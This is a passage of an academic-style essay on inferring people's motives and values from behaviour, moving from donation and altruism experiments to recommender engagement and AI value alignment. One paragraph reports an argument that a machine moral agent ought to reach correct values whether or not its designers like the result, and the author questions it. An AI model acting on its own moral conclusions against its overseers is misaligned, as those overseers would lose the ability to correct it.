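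This is why he thinks a single preference ranking can't describe both. Economists often use one ranking to predict a person's choices and to measure her welfare. That works for the sympathetic Nora, who chooses to give and is happier for it. For the committed Nora, a ranking with giving at the top predicts her choice but wrongly implies that the gift made her better off. A ranking with keeping at the top describes her welfare correctly but predicts the wrong choice.

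Sen therefore proposes using several rankings, and a metaranking that ranks them. Nora could have one ranking for her welfare and another for her actual choices, and judge it morally better to act on the second. An economist who follows Thoma in using a single ranking only to describe choices avoids the mistake, but has to find out what is good for Nora in some other way.

Doing her duty might also make Nora happier than any alternative would. Sen says this can still be commitment, provided she would have done the same in some case where it didn't make her happiest. Her motive therefore depends partly on what she would do in other circumstances, which the observer may be able to arrange.

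### A gift that nobody sees

Suppose the observer thinks Nora either cares about the recipients or wants people to see her giving, and considers the two motives equally likely. She gives with probability 0.9 under either motive when someone is watching. When nobody is watching, the probability is 0.8 if she cares about the recipients and 0.2 if she wants to be seen.

Under Bayes' rule, the observer multiplies his odds by the ratio of these probabilities. A watched gift multiplies them by 0.9/0.9, or 1, so they stay even no matter how many watched gifts he sees. An unwatched gift multiplies them by 0.8/0.2, or 4, which raises the probability that she cares about the recipients from 0.5 to 0.8. A second unwatched gift would raise it to about 0.94. If she had kept her money the first time she was alone, the probability would have fallen to 0.2.

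The observer can therefore learn more from one gift to an anonymous collection box than from years of office collections, but only if Nora believes she is alone. The figures 0.8 and 0.2 are also the observer's own estimates of what people with each motive would do. If people who want to be seen often give in private too, perhaps out of habit, he learns less from her unwatched gift.

### Helping when it is easy to leave

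In 1981 the psychologist Daniel Batson and colleagues varied people's circumstances to study why they help someone who is suffering. A helper may want to end the other person's suffering or her own distress at watching it. If she only wants to end her own distress, leaving would work just as well.

In their first experiment, 44 female students watched what they thought was a live broadcast of another student, Elaine, receiving electric shocks. It was a recording, and Elaine was acting. The researchers told some students that they would watch only two rounds of shocks, and others that they would watch all of them. They also gave each student a questionnaire that Elaine had supposedly filled in. Its answers were either much like the student's own or very different, because people tend to feel more empathy for those who resemble them. Then the researchers asked each student whether she would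 take the remaining shocks in Elaine's place.

| Share who offered to take Elaine's place | Elaine seemed different | Elaine seemed similar |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to stop watching | 18% | 91% |
| Hard to stop watching | 64% | 82% |

Most of the students who thought Elaine was different from them helped only when they would otherwise have had to keep watching. Those who thought she was similar usually helped in either case, as we would expect if they wanted her suffering to end. Each group had 11 students, so the 9-point difference between the two groups who thought she was similar represents one person.

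A second experiment, with 48 students, used a fake drug instead of the questionnaire. Some students believed the drug caused uneasiness, so they blamed it for their uneasiness and took their feelings about Elaine to be mostly concern for her. When they could easily stop watching, 83% offered to help. Others believed the drug caused warmth and sensitivity, so they took their feelings about Elaine to be mostly distress. Only 33% of them offered to help when they could easily stop watching.

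These results are evidence against the idea that everyone helps only to get away from an unpleasant sight. But a student who left could still remember what she had seen. If she felt for Elaine, she might have helped to avoid feeling guilty later, or because she looked forward to sharing Elaine's relief. Both motives concern the student's own feelings, and either could lead her to help even when leaving is easy.

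Researchers then had to test these rival explanations separately. *Empathic joy and the empathy-altruism hypothesis* (1991) reports three experiments on whether people help because they hope to share the other person's relief. In one, people could help a young woman, but only some of them expected to hear afterwards whether her situation had improved. If people with strong empathy help in order to share her joy, they should help less when they won't hear about it. In the other two, people learned that someone in need had a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of improving, and could then choose whether to get news of that person. Those who wanted to share the person's joy should have been more eager for the news when it was more likely to be good. None of the three experiments produced the predicted pattern. Other researchers made it easier for people to put the victim out of their minds, and found that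 those who felt more empathy still helped more.

In *Evidence for Altruism*, Batson and Shaw (1991) conclude that the tests up to then impressively supported the view that empathy produces a truly altruistic motive. In 1997 Robert Cialdini and colleagues proposed instead that people who feel empathy for someone often also feel at one with her, so a helper who sees part of herself in Elaine may be partly helping herself. Making Elaine seem similar could easily produce this feeling of oneness. This objection is harder to settle by experiment than the one about joy, because it is partly about what counts as helping oneself.

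I think Batson's side has the stronger argument about each rival explanation it tested. But an experiment can rule out only motives that somebody has thought of, so it can't address Kant's worry about motives nobody has identified.

### Generosity when people can avoid knowing

Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) varied what participants knew about the effects of their choice. In their experiment, a participant chose between option A, which paid her 6 dollars and a stranger 1 dollar, and option B, which paid them 5 dollars each. When participants could see all the payments, 74% chose B.

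In another version, A still paid the participant 6 dollars and B still paid her 5, but she didn't know which option was better for the stranger. The stranger's payments were equally likely to be the same as before or swapped, which would make A better for both. She could find out for free by clicking a button. *Willful ignorance in social decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) reports that 44% of participants chose without clicking. Among participants for whom A was worse for the stranger, 37% chose B, half the share in the first version.

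Anyone who wanted the stranger to do well had a reason to click. Dana, Weber and Kuang concluded that many people in the first version had been fair mainly because they disliked appearing unfair, to themselves or to others.

Some people may have stayed ignorant just to avoid an extra click. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, replaced the button with two folders, one that revealed the stranger's payments and one that didn't, so staying ignorant took as much effort as finding out. They also arranged the payments so that even the experimenters couldn't tell who had chosen what. Fair choices fell from 78% to 22%. Only 54 students took part, half of them as recipients who made no choice, so the size of the fall is uncertain. But 53% of those who could stay ignorant did so, and all of them took the extra dollar.

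*Ignorance by Choice* (2023), which combines 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people, confirms that people avoid such information but finds a smaller effect on their generosity. It reports that 40% avoided the information, and that altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when people had it, compared with 37 points in the original experiment. The paper finds the evidence consistent with people looking for an excuse to be selfish while still thinking well of themselves.

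Other researchers doubt that excuses explain most of it. Once a participant has decided not to click, A is the obvious choice because it pays her more and, as far as she knows, is as likely to help the stranger as to harm him. So a participant who didn't click because she was confused or inattentive would choose A, just like one who wanted an excuse.

Exley and Kessler (2021), in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, tested this by giving the participant's payment to someone else, so that she chose between payments for two strangers and had no selfish choice to excuse. Many participants still avoided the information. By comparing the two settings in studies with 4,626 people, they estimated that at most 19% to 34% of avoidance in the original game came from a concern with looking good, including to oneself. They also found, in the 2023 version of the paper with 6,421 people, that this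 concern mattered less than one might have expected.

tho Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler (2026), in *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making*, followed the same people through several such choices. When participants divided money between themselves and a charity, 22.5% chose to stay ignorant. When they divided it between two charities, 20.4% did, a difference small enough to be chance. Even when one option was plainly better for one charity and no worse for the other, 13.5% didn't look.

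These averages don't show how people differed. About 17% of participants chose generously when they could see everything and selfishly when they could stay ignorant, while 3% did the reverse. Of the decisions to stay ignorant when the participant's own money was at stake, 41% came from people who stayed ignorant only then. Some of them probably wanted an excuse. Others may have been selfish in both settings and seen no point in looking.

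Small changes to the experiment also affect how many people stay ignorant. Grossman and Hua report that the share ranged from 16% to 73% across 14 studies, and fell sharply in an experiment that revealed the payments by default. People may find it harder to excuse themselves if they have to refuse the information, but a default would also inform those who weren't paying attention.

The experiments are therefore good evidence that much generosity depends on seeing the consequences, but weaker evidence about why. A person who doesn't click because she is distracted may care a good deal about the stranger once someone tells her what he will get.

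### When Nora is her own audience

Choices in these experiments were anonymous, so people had little reason to worry about what others would think. They could still worry about how they would judge themselves. *Moral wiggle room and group favoritism among political partisans* describes this concern as if a person had two selves, one who acts and one who later judges the act from imperfect memory. Nora can judge herself in this way too when she gives alone.

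The observer should therefore add a third possible motive, that Nora gives because she wants to think of herself as generous. Suppose he starts by treating all three motives as equally likely, and assumes she would give unwatched with probability 0.8 if she had either this motive or cared about the recipients. After she gives alone once, the probability that she wants to be seen falls to 11%, and the probabilities of the other two motives rise to 44% each. Those two will remain equally likely however many more times she gives alone.

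He could try to separate the two motives by offering her an honest report on the charity, this time for free. Suppose she reads it with probability 0.9 if she cares about the recipients, but only 0.3 if she wants to feel generous, since bad news would spoil the feeling. If she reads it, caring becomes three times as likely as wanting to feel generous. If she doesn't, he should remember Exley and Kessler's participants and allow that she may just have been busy.

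### Wanting and liking

Even if the observer works out why Nora gave, he may still not know what he should help her get. Patrick Butlin argued in *AI Alignment and Human Reward* (2021) that people value things in several ways. They have desires and preferences of various kinds, and if their brains learn by reinforcement, they also have internal reward signals that strengthen whatever led to a good outcome. Anyone building a machine to learn human values therefore has to decide which of these it should learn. Butlin considered the brain's reward function as a candidate. He found some reason to think that a machine that promoted it would help people live well, but also a lot of uncertainty, because psychologists and philosophers haven't settled how the reward function works or what it represents.

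The different kinds of valuing don't always go together. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge and colleagues removed almost all the dopamine, a chemical messenger, from parts of rats' brains. The rats stopped eating and would have starved without help. But when the researchers put sugar in their mouths, the rats licked their lips, a sign of pleasure in rats and human babies, as much as before. In a later experiment, mice with unusually high dopamine ran to a sweet reward faster than ordinary mice but showed no more signs of enjoying it. Berridge concluded that wanting something and liking it depend on partly separate systems in the brain.

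He and Terry Robinson used this distinction to explain addiction, in which a person may want a drug more and more without enjoying it more. Something milder could happen to Nora. Her colleague's thanks may have pleased her at first, and she now feels an urge to give whenever he walks over with his tin, although the thanks no longer please her. An observer who recorded only her choices would find a strong preference for giving and couldn't tell that the pleasure had gone.

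He might notice if he also watched her face. A smile is also behaviour, and Berridge's evidence about liking came from watching the rats' tongue movements. He would still have to assume that her expression reflects pleasure, which is a riskier assumption for Nora than for a rat because she may smile to be polite. He would also have to decide whether to help her get what she wants or what she likes.

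### Asking people why they did it

The observer could ask Nora why she gave, but she has a reason to give a flattering answer. Suppose the probability that she says she cares about the recipients is 0.95 if she does care and 0.8 if she wants to be seen giving. If the observer started with even odds, this answer raises the probability that she cares to only 54%. Suppose she otherwise admits that she gave because her colleague was looking, with probability 0.05 if she cares and 0.2 if she wants to be seen. That answer raises the probability that she wants to be seen to 80%.

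Honest people can also be wrong about their motives. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who were asked to choose the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers picked the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned its position, and when the researchers suggested it, nearly all of them denied that it had mattered.

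Nisbett and Wilson also found that people who had only heard an experiment described often explained the participants' behaviour in the same way as the participants themselves. They concluded that people often explain their own behaviour with general theories about why anyone would act that way. If so, Nora's explanation of why she gave the gift may be no more accurate than a stranger's guess.

Ben Newell and David Shanks questioned the stockings example in 2014. The shoppers probably looked at the pairs from left to right and, finding no difference, chose the last one. If so, position affected only the order in which they looked, and they could have been right to deny that they chose a pair because it was on the right. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon had argued in 1980 that people are much better at reporting what is currently on their minds than at reconstructing the causes of what they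 did.

Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know a great deal about themselves that others don't, including what they feel and plan to do. Nora can probably say truthfully that she cares about sick children and that she noticed her colleague looking at her. She is less reliable about which of these made her give. The observer would do better to ask what she was thinking as she reached for her purse than to ask for her reasons a month later, and he should check her answer against what she does when nobody is looking.

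### Motives that stay together

Some motives are too closely connected for any of these methods to separate. Suppose Nora wants to be a generous person, and thinks that a generous person checks whether her gifts do any good and gives them in secret. She will read the report and use the anonymous box, just as she would if she cared only about the recipients. Someone who wants to do her duty and someone who wants to be sure she has done it will almost always act alike. This is close to the case that worried Kant, because the wish to think well of oneself is a form of self-love.

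Nora may also have two motives, either of which would have been enough to make her give. The observer might establish that she gives to anonymous boxes because she cares about the recipients, and gives to causes she thinks useless if a colleague is watching. He would then know that she has both motives, but not which of them led to last Tuesday's gift, or whether both did. The colleague could want to know this when deciding whether to admire her, but the observer doesn't need it to predict her next gift, because the prediction depends on the motives she has and how strong they are.

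Nora's motive matters for prediction when her circumstances change so that different motives would lead her to act differently. Suppose the charity has always read out its donors' names and is thinking of stopping. Its records contain only gifts that were announced, so an observer who began by thinking the two motives equally likely still does, and he predicts that half of the donors like Nora will go on giving. If they all share the same motive, the true figure is either 80% or 20%, depending on which motive it is. He could find out by not having the names read at one small collection before the charity changes its policy everywhere.

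## From what people do to what they endorse and ought to value

If the charity stops reading out donors' names and Nora then stops giving, the observer can be fairly sure that she gave for the applause. To learn what she ought to value, he still has to find out what she endorses and whether she is right to endorse it.

### Wanting to want

In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt compared two addicts who crave and take the same drug. One hates his craving and struggles against it, while the other is glad of it and would try to revive it if it faded. They have opposite second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires.

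A person can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. In another of Frankfurt's examples, a doctor who treats addicts wants to feel a craving for the drug so that he can understand his patients, but he doesn't want to take it. Frankfurt therefore gave most weight to which desire a person wants to act on. Nora might want to donate out of concern for the recipients rather than love of applause.

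David Lewis, who asked how the physical facts about Karl settle what Karl wants, proposed that to value something is to have a second-order desire, a desire to desire it (in his part of the symposium *Dispositional Theories of Value*; Smith, Lewis and Johnston, 1989). On this account, Nora values helping the recipients if she wants to want to help them, even if she only ever gives for applause.

Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a desire doesn't gain authority just by being about another desire. Nora may want to lose her love of applause only because her parents taught her to be ashamed of it, and she may want to lose the shame too. If a desire counts only when a higher one supports it, the higher one needs support too, and so on without end. Frankfurt later answered that the series can stop when a person is wholehearted, meaning that she has settled what she wants and is no longer in conflict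 about it. Many people probably reach that point about many things, but his answer doesn't help while Nora is still divided.

The observer can often see signs of second-order desires. If Nora sets up a monthly donation that none of her colleagues will hear about, she may be trying to give without needing applause, or she may just be saving time. Even if he reads her correctly, he still needs a reason to favour the desire she wishes she had over the one she acts on.

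### Users who stay longer than they want

Social media companies estimate what millions of users want from what they click on and how long they stay. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares such a company to a party host whose guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host might conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, when the guest wants the host to take it away.

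Their model gives each user an impulsive self and a reflective self. After each post or video, the impulsive self wants another with probability p, and then the user carries on without thinking. If it doesn't, the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self gets an average value of v from each item until it has had enough, and after each item there is a probability q that it still wants more. Every item also costs W, the value of what the user could have been doing instead. On average, she will look at

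1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

items per visit, and her reflective self will gain

(v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The left-hand term in each formula covers the items she wanted on reflection, and the right-hand one covers those she looked at afterwards because she couldn't stop. If her expected gain is negative, she doesn't open the app.

Suppose v is 3, W is 1 and q is 0.5. The table shows what happens as the company makes its content harder to put down.

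| Chance that the impulsive self wants another item | Items per visit | Gain to the reflective self |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| Above 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

A company that measures only the length of visits would see them grow steadily longer until its users suddenly left. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the company can change only this chance, the content that keeps people longest leaves them with no gain.

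Longer visits can also mean that users are better off. If the impulsive self never interferes and the company makes its content more interesting, raising q from 1/2 to 2/3, visits again grow from two items to three, but the gain rises from 4 to 6. The company can't tell from the length of visits whether it has helped or harmed its users.

Engagement can mislead even when people have no impulsive self. A user may have to watch a long series of instructional videos to learn what one short video could have taught her. If each video is worth only 1.5 to her and q is 0.8, she watches five and gains 2.5, which is less than she gained from two good ones.

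The company in this model wants only to make its users better off, but it fails because it treats their behaviour as a record of their preferences. In the third row of the table, for example, a user wanted two items but looked at five. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that companies also ask people whether a visit was worthwhile, or how long they had wanted to stay.

But the model doesn't justify favouring the reflective self. Kleinberg and colleagues choose to treat its preferences as the user's actual ones, which is a normative assumption, like siding with Nora's pledges over her refusals. This seems right for the crisps, but less obviously right for a man whose reflective self approves only of work and would count every evening he spent laughing with friends as a loss.

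### What Twitter users said they wanted

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested how far engagement and stated preferences differ on a real platform. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users. A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Twitter's ranking chose tweets by predicting whether the user would reply, share, linger and so on. The newest-first list reflects only the user's choice of accounts, so comparing the two lists shows what the ranking adds to that choice.

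The researchers mixed the two sets of tweets in random order. They asked each person what emotions each tweet's author was expressing, how the tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The table gives the average differences in standard deviations, a measure of how much the answers normally vary. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Twitter's ranking compared with newest-first | Difference |
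|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by readers | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by readers | +0.12 |
| Reader wants tweets like this (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like this (political tweets) | −0.18 |

Earlier experiments at Twitter had found that people spend more time on the site with the engagement ranking. Yet Milli and colleagues found that people barely preferred its tweets overall, and liked its political tweets less than the ones they would have seen without it. The ranking would therefore have seemed a clear success if judged by time spent, but a failure if judged by what users said about political tweets.

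The researchers then made a third list for each person from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that the person most wanted to see. These lists contained less anger and hostility than Twitter's, but the hostility fell almost entirely because people had left out attacks on their own political side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's lists. The researchers suggest that favouring one's own political side may be partly a deliberate preference, not just a reflex that the ranking exploits.

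This last result is tentative because the engagement ranking had already selected half of the tweets to choose from. People might have welcomed polite tweets from the other side if there had been more of them. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey.

Milli and colleagues measured what users said they wanted, which is closer to endorsement than a click is, but not the same. A user may say he wants more tweets mocking his opponents and still wish he enjoyed them less. To learn that, the researchers would have had to ask him what he thinks of his own taste.

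### Is there a rational self underneath?

Kleinberg and colleagues' reflective self has stable preferences and plans ahead. Many economists who study human error assume that everyone has something like it. When a person's choices are inconsistent, these economists treat some of the choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen without the mistakes. For example, the economist Richard Thaler and the lawyer Cass Sunstein describe bad decisions as ones that people wouldn't have made if they had paid full attention and had complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

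Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that this approach treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. Economists who take this approach often know a great deal about the shell, such as how attention and habit distort choices. But they have no psychological account of the agent inside, and simply assume that it is rational and knows what it wants.

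In one experiment that Infante and colleagues discuss, some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money, while others received the mug and then said how much they would sell it for. Both groups left with either a mug or some money. The median value was 3.12 dollars for those choosing and 7.12 dollars for those selling, probably because losing a mug feels worse than not gaining one. This difference hardly seems reasonable, but we can't tell from it whether 3.12 is too low or 7.12 is too high.

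In another experiment, workers chose a free snack to be delivered a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, picked unhealthy snacks more often than those who chose just after lunch, even when the delivery time was the same. Being hungry when they chose is a poor reason to prefer a Mars bar a week later. Again, it doesn't follow that they should have chosen an apple instead.

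Infante and colleagues accept that some cases are easy. If someone buys electricity on a complicated tariff when the same electricity is available for less, she has made a mistake, because nobody wants to pay more for the same thing. The observer can rank tariffs by price without knowing anything about her. He has no such ranking for mugs or for Nora's gift. If Nora gives £20 when the page suggests £20 and £5 when it suggests £5, he can show that the suggestion influenced her both times, but he can't work out what she would have given without any influence, and there may be no such amount.

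*The econ within or the econ above* defends the economists by distinguishing procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. It argues that economists need only the structural kind to make sense of purified preferences, so they don't have to imagine a reasoner inside each person. This answers the charge about psychology. But a student could make her attitudes fit together by valuing the mug at 3 dollars in both situations or at 7 dollars in both, so she may still need some other reason to pick a figure.

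*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* finds that the main approaches differ in which axiom they use to infer welfare from behaviour. Some assume that what is good for a person doesn't depend on the context of her choice. Others assume consumer sovereignty, which roughly means that she is the judge of what is good for her. In the mug example, an economist can't assign one value to the mug in both situations without overruling some of the students' answers.

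Infante and colleagues' criticism is most convincing when people haven't decided which of their conflicting desires they endorse. The guest who hopes the host will move the crisps has already said which desire he wants to act on, so the host can help him without a theory of an inner agent. Most of the students with mugs had probably never thought about which of their desires they endorsed. Nora, too, may decide which gift she endorses only when the observer asks her, and her answer may depend on how he asks.

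### The naturalistic fallacy

Suppose that Nora, after careful thought, endorses giving to people nearby and nothing to strangers abroad. A machine that learned its ethics from her might conclude that strangers abroad have no claim on anyone's help.

Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018), in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, think that no amount of observation could justify a conclusion about what people ought to value. They say that researchers who want to teach machines ethics through observation commit the naturalistic fallacy. G. E. Moore introduced the term in 1903, mainly to attack definitions of "good" in natural terms, but Kim and colleagues use it for inferring what ought to be from what is. In their example, someone observes that few people tell the truth and concludes that not telling the truth is ethical.

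They rely on the philosopher Daniel Singer's principle that no valid argument leads from purely non-normative premises to a *relevantly* normative conclusion. Singer includes the word "relevantly" to rule out arguments like this one: few people tell the truth, so either not everyone tells the truth or lying is ethical. The argument is valid and its conclusion contains the word "ethical", but it gives no reason to think that lying is ethical.

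Kim, Donaldson and Hooker's *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) traces the mistake to two meanings of "values". The word can mean what people regard as desirable, which an observer can study, or ethical principles, which no one can learn from observation alone. An engineer may show that a machine has learned what people regard as desirable, say that it has learned human values, and then treat it as if it had learned ethics.

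One premise seems to be enough to repair the argument:

1. Machines ought to have our values.
2. We value keeping promises.
3. Therefore, machines ought to value keeping promises.

This is valid and commits no fallacy, because the first premise is already normative. Kim and colleagues agree that this reply closes the logical gap, but they reject the premise. Most people cheat a little, and a machine that copied them would do harm. They also call the premise self-defeating, because people don't want to have all the values they observe in others. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from the people who talked to it on Twitter. Users sent it racist and misogynistic messages, it began sending similar messages back, and Microsoft shut it down.

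Engineers can keep bad examples away from a machine. Kim and colleagues describe a robotic wheelchair that learned to keep to the right by watching pedestrians. On a crowded street in New York, it might have learned to jostle people instead. It behaved well because its designers had chosen polite pedestrians for it to watch, so Kim and colleagues say its ethics came from its trainers' principles.

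Their objection works against the premise that machines ought to do what people do, but it is weaker against the premise that machines ought to have the values people *endorse*. Most people who cheat a little don't think cheating is good, and many would like to stop, so a machine could learn to value honesty from dishonest people. This premise also isn't self-defeating in the same way, because the machine would take into account attitudes such as Nora's dislike of her neighbour's rudeness.

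But people have also endorsed terrible things after much thought. Kim and colleagues mention a constitutional convention in Pennsylvania in the 1830s that voted 77 to 45 to deny Black men the vote. We could amend the premise again and hold that machines ought to have the values people would endorse if they were well informed and heard from everyone affected. That premise is better because it relies on moral judgements about who should be heard, which nobody learned just by counting votes.

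Kim and colleagues have therefore shown that an observer who wants to learn what is right needs a moral premise from a source other than behaviour. This doesn't rule out machines that learn what people want. A machine could help Nora give to local causes without concluding that strangers abroad have no claim to her help. Russell's proposed machine pursues human preferences because its designers gave it that objective, so it doesn't have to infer that the preferences are good, although its designers need a moral reason for building it that way.

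### Principles first, observation second

Kim and colleagues want to derive ethical principles by reasoning and then use observation to apply them. According to their generalisation principle, a plan is ethical only if the person can rationally believe that her reasons would still apply if everyone who had them acted the same way. Suppose a man steals a watch from an open display because he wants it and can get away with it. If everyone with those reasons did the same, shops would lock up their watches and he couldn't get away with it, so his plan fails the test.

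Observation can help apply the test. Shopkeepers could tell a researcher how they would respond to widespread theft, and their answers would be evidence that the plan fails, but not that the test is the right one. Similarly, if Nora refuses to give because other people will give enough, the observer can find out whether the charity would survive if everybody refused for that reason.

The principle seems to give the wrong answer in some harmless cases. Suppose Nora swims early on Tuesdays because the pool is empty then. She can't believe it would still be empty if everyone who wanted an empty pool came at that time, yet she does nothing wrong by going. Kim and colleagues could reply that her real reasons are more general, perhaps that she likes to swim at whatever time suits her and others. But someone then has to decide which description of her reasons is right. Kim and colleagues say they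 don't aim to defend this kind of ethics in detail, so their proposal is better as an account of how facts and principles could fit together than as a source of the principles.

### How far the comparison with Hume goes

Kim and colleagues' charge goes back to David Hume, who noticed in the eighteenth century that writers on morality move from "is" to "ought" without explaining how. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this gap with their theorem that any reward function fits a person's behaviour if we choose the right planner.

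The comparison holds in an important respect, because in both cases the conclusion needs a kind of premise that the evidence doesn't contain, so more evidence of the same kind won't help. Saying that Nora made a mistake when she failed to give on a quiet afternoon also involves judging how she should have reasoned, so part of Armstrong and Mindermann's missing premise is normative in Hume's sense too.

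But what Nora wants may be a fact about her. If forgetting about charity and being unable to refuse a colleague are different states of her brain, someone who knew enough about brains might find out which she is in. Doing so would solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem but not Hume's, because she might want the wrong things. Conversely, if the observer somehow learned that everyone ought to give to strangers abroad, he still wouldn't know whether Nora wanted to.

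### What a subjectivist and a realist would look for

Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can cross Hume's gap because they disagree about what makes something valuable. Subjectivists think value depends on people's attitudes. Lewis defines a value as something of the appropriate category that, under ideal conditions, we would be disposed to value. If he is right, facts about our psychology determine what is valuable, and an observer could in principle discover those facts.

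For Lewis, conditions are ideal when we imagine the thing in question as fully and vividly as possible. To learn whether giving to strangers abroad is a value for Nora, the observer would help her imagine their lives in as much detail as she can, then ask what she wants to want. Her past donations are poor evidence because she made them without imagining any of this. Lewis also asks who "we" are. If Nora and her sister would value different things after imagining them equally well, there may be no single answer about what is valuable for both of them.

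Michael Smith, in the same symposium, ties rightness to reason instead. He points out that people in Leningrad who love their city don't think a Berliner who would rather stay in Berlin is making a mistake, but we do think something is wrong with a person who doesn't care about justice. Smith argues that this makes sense only if reason requires us to care about justice. On his view, an act is right if the person would want to do it after deliberating by valid principles, such as the principle that relieving someone's pain is desirable, other things being equal.

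An observer who agrees with Smith must know which principles are valid to tell whether Nora reflected well, so he can't just record the result of her reflection. Smith admits that there may be no such principles, in which case every judgement that an act is right would, strictly speaking, be false. Lewis did not need such principles, and refused to count the disposition to value genuine values as part of rationality.

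Many moral realists go further and hold that moral facts don't depend on what anyone would want, however well they deliberated. For them, Nora's considered view is like a student's answer to a sum, which is evidence of the right answer only if the student is good at sums. *Against Coercion* (2026) makes a similar comparison, noting that a human, a machine and an extraterrestrial who follow a correct proof will all reach the same result. It draws the bold conclusion that if there are objective moral truths, and a machine is a genuine moral agent, the machine should arrive at the right values even if its designers failed to state them, and whether or not the designers like the result.

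Such a machine would hardly need to watch Nora. But the argument assumes the machine would act on what it found out. People often believe they ought to give money away but keep it anyway, and it isn't clear why a machine couldn't do the same. If a machine made surprising moral claims, we would also find it hard to tell whether it had discovered something or gone wrong.

This is a difficulty for realists in general. A teacher can check a sum against a proof, but people mostly check a moral claim by comparing it with other judgements they are confident about. So in practice, a realist and a follower of Lewis would both ask people for their considered views. They would disagree about what to do if everyone, after imagining everything as vividly as possible, still endorsed ignoring strangers abroad. Lewis's follower would have no further evidence to look for, while the realist could think that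 everyone was wrong.

### Norms, blame and apology

So far, the observer has tried to describe Nora's values as a set of rewards. In *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) doubt that rewards are enough to describe ethical behaviour, even if everyone the machine watches behaves well.

They begin with a simulated shopper who considers only her own gains and losses. A trinket costs 30 dollars and is worth 60 to her. If she buys it, she gains 30. If she steals it, she gains 60 but loses 100 if someone catches her, so stealing is better for her on average than buying whenever the chance of getting caught is below 30%. A machine that learned from her would learn to steal. It might also learn that she dislikes getting caught, but not that she has done anything wrong.

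Good behaviour can also be hard to capture because what someone ought to do may depend on what happened earlier. Arnold and colleagues give an abstract example, which we can restate in terms of washing up. Nora and a colleague wash the office cups on alternate days. The kitchen looks the same each afternoon, but she ought to wash up only if her colleague did so yesterday. If the observer describes the situation as "dirty cups in the sink", he can give washing up a higher, lower or equal reward compared with leaving the cups. Any fixed rule he derives from these rewards, including tossing a coin, will be right only half the time.

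The observer can fix this by adding whose turn it is to his description of the situation. Arnold and colleagues accept that, but reply that he needs some other way to find out which parts of the past matter. If he includes everything that has ever happened, no situation will occur twice and he can't learn anything general. Similarly, in the case of Nora and the last apple, the observer had to understand manners before he could describe her options. The example shows that an observer who uses rewards must already understand something about norms, not that rewards can never represent a norm.

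Arnold and colleagues also argue that we judge people by their intentions and reasons, and by what they could have done instead. Suppose two women walk past a man who has collapsed, and only one sees him. They make the same movements, but we blame only the one who saw him. A reward function inferred from their movements can't represent that difference. And if a machine makes a mistake, people will want it to explain what it was trying to do and why. It can't give that explanation if it has learned only to reproduce behaviour.

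But people blame, excuse and apologise to one another, and an observer can record this. Suppose he thinks it equally likely that Nora gives because she feels obliged to and that she gives just because she likes to. One month she forgets. If she would apologise with probability 0.8 in the first case and 0.2 in the second, an apology raises the probability that she feels obliged from 50% to 80%. If she apologises when she forgot but not when the bank's website was down, he also learns what she counts as an excuse. This is evidence about counterfactuals, because the excuse implies that she would have given if she could.

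Blame can also help him tell norms from tastes. A colleague who merely dislikes Nora's choice of charity may tease her about it, but one who thinks she broke a promise will expect an explanation. Smith saw the same difference between disliking a person and thinking that he has made a mistake.

So recorded blame and apology supply some of what Arnold and colleagues find missing. But people also apologise to keep the peace, as when an employee says sorry to an unreasonable manager without believing that she did anything wrong. And blame reveals which norms people enforce, including bad ones. In a town that blamed people for sheltering runaway slaves, the observer would learn that sheltering them was forbidden. He would be right about the town, but if he concluded that sheltering them was wrong, he would commit the fallacy that Kim and colleagues describe.

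Arnold and colleagues propose to state norms explicitly and let the machine seek rewards only in ways the norms allow. In their illustration, a machine on a three-by-three grid can reach either of two goals. The nearer goal may bring a larger reward, but a norm forbids it, so the machine learns to go to the other one. They hope machines could learn such norms from instructions in ordinary language as well as from examples.

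Kim and colleagues object that this only moves the problem. If the machine learns ethical norms where the constraints leave room, it commits the fallacy there, and if it learns facts, those facts can't create obligations. The objection overlooks how much people care about choices between permissible options. Even after the norms rule out theft and fraud, Nora still has to choose between a hospital and a library. If both are permissible, her preference can reasonably decide, and a machine that learns her preference hasn't drawn a moral conclusion from a fact.

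### Standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are a poor substitute for values. They propose that an AI system should follow the normative standards appropriate to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, instead of maximising the preferences of its user or of humanity. They also propose that the people the system affects should negotiate and agree on those standards.

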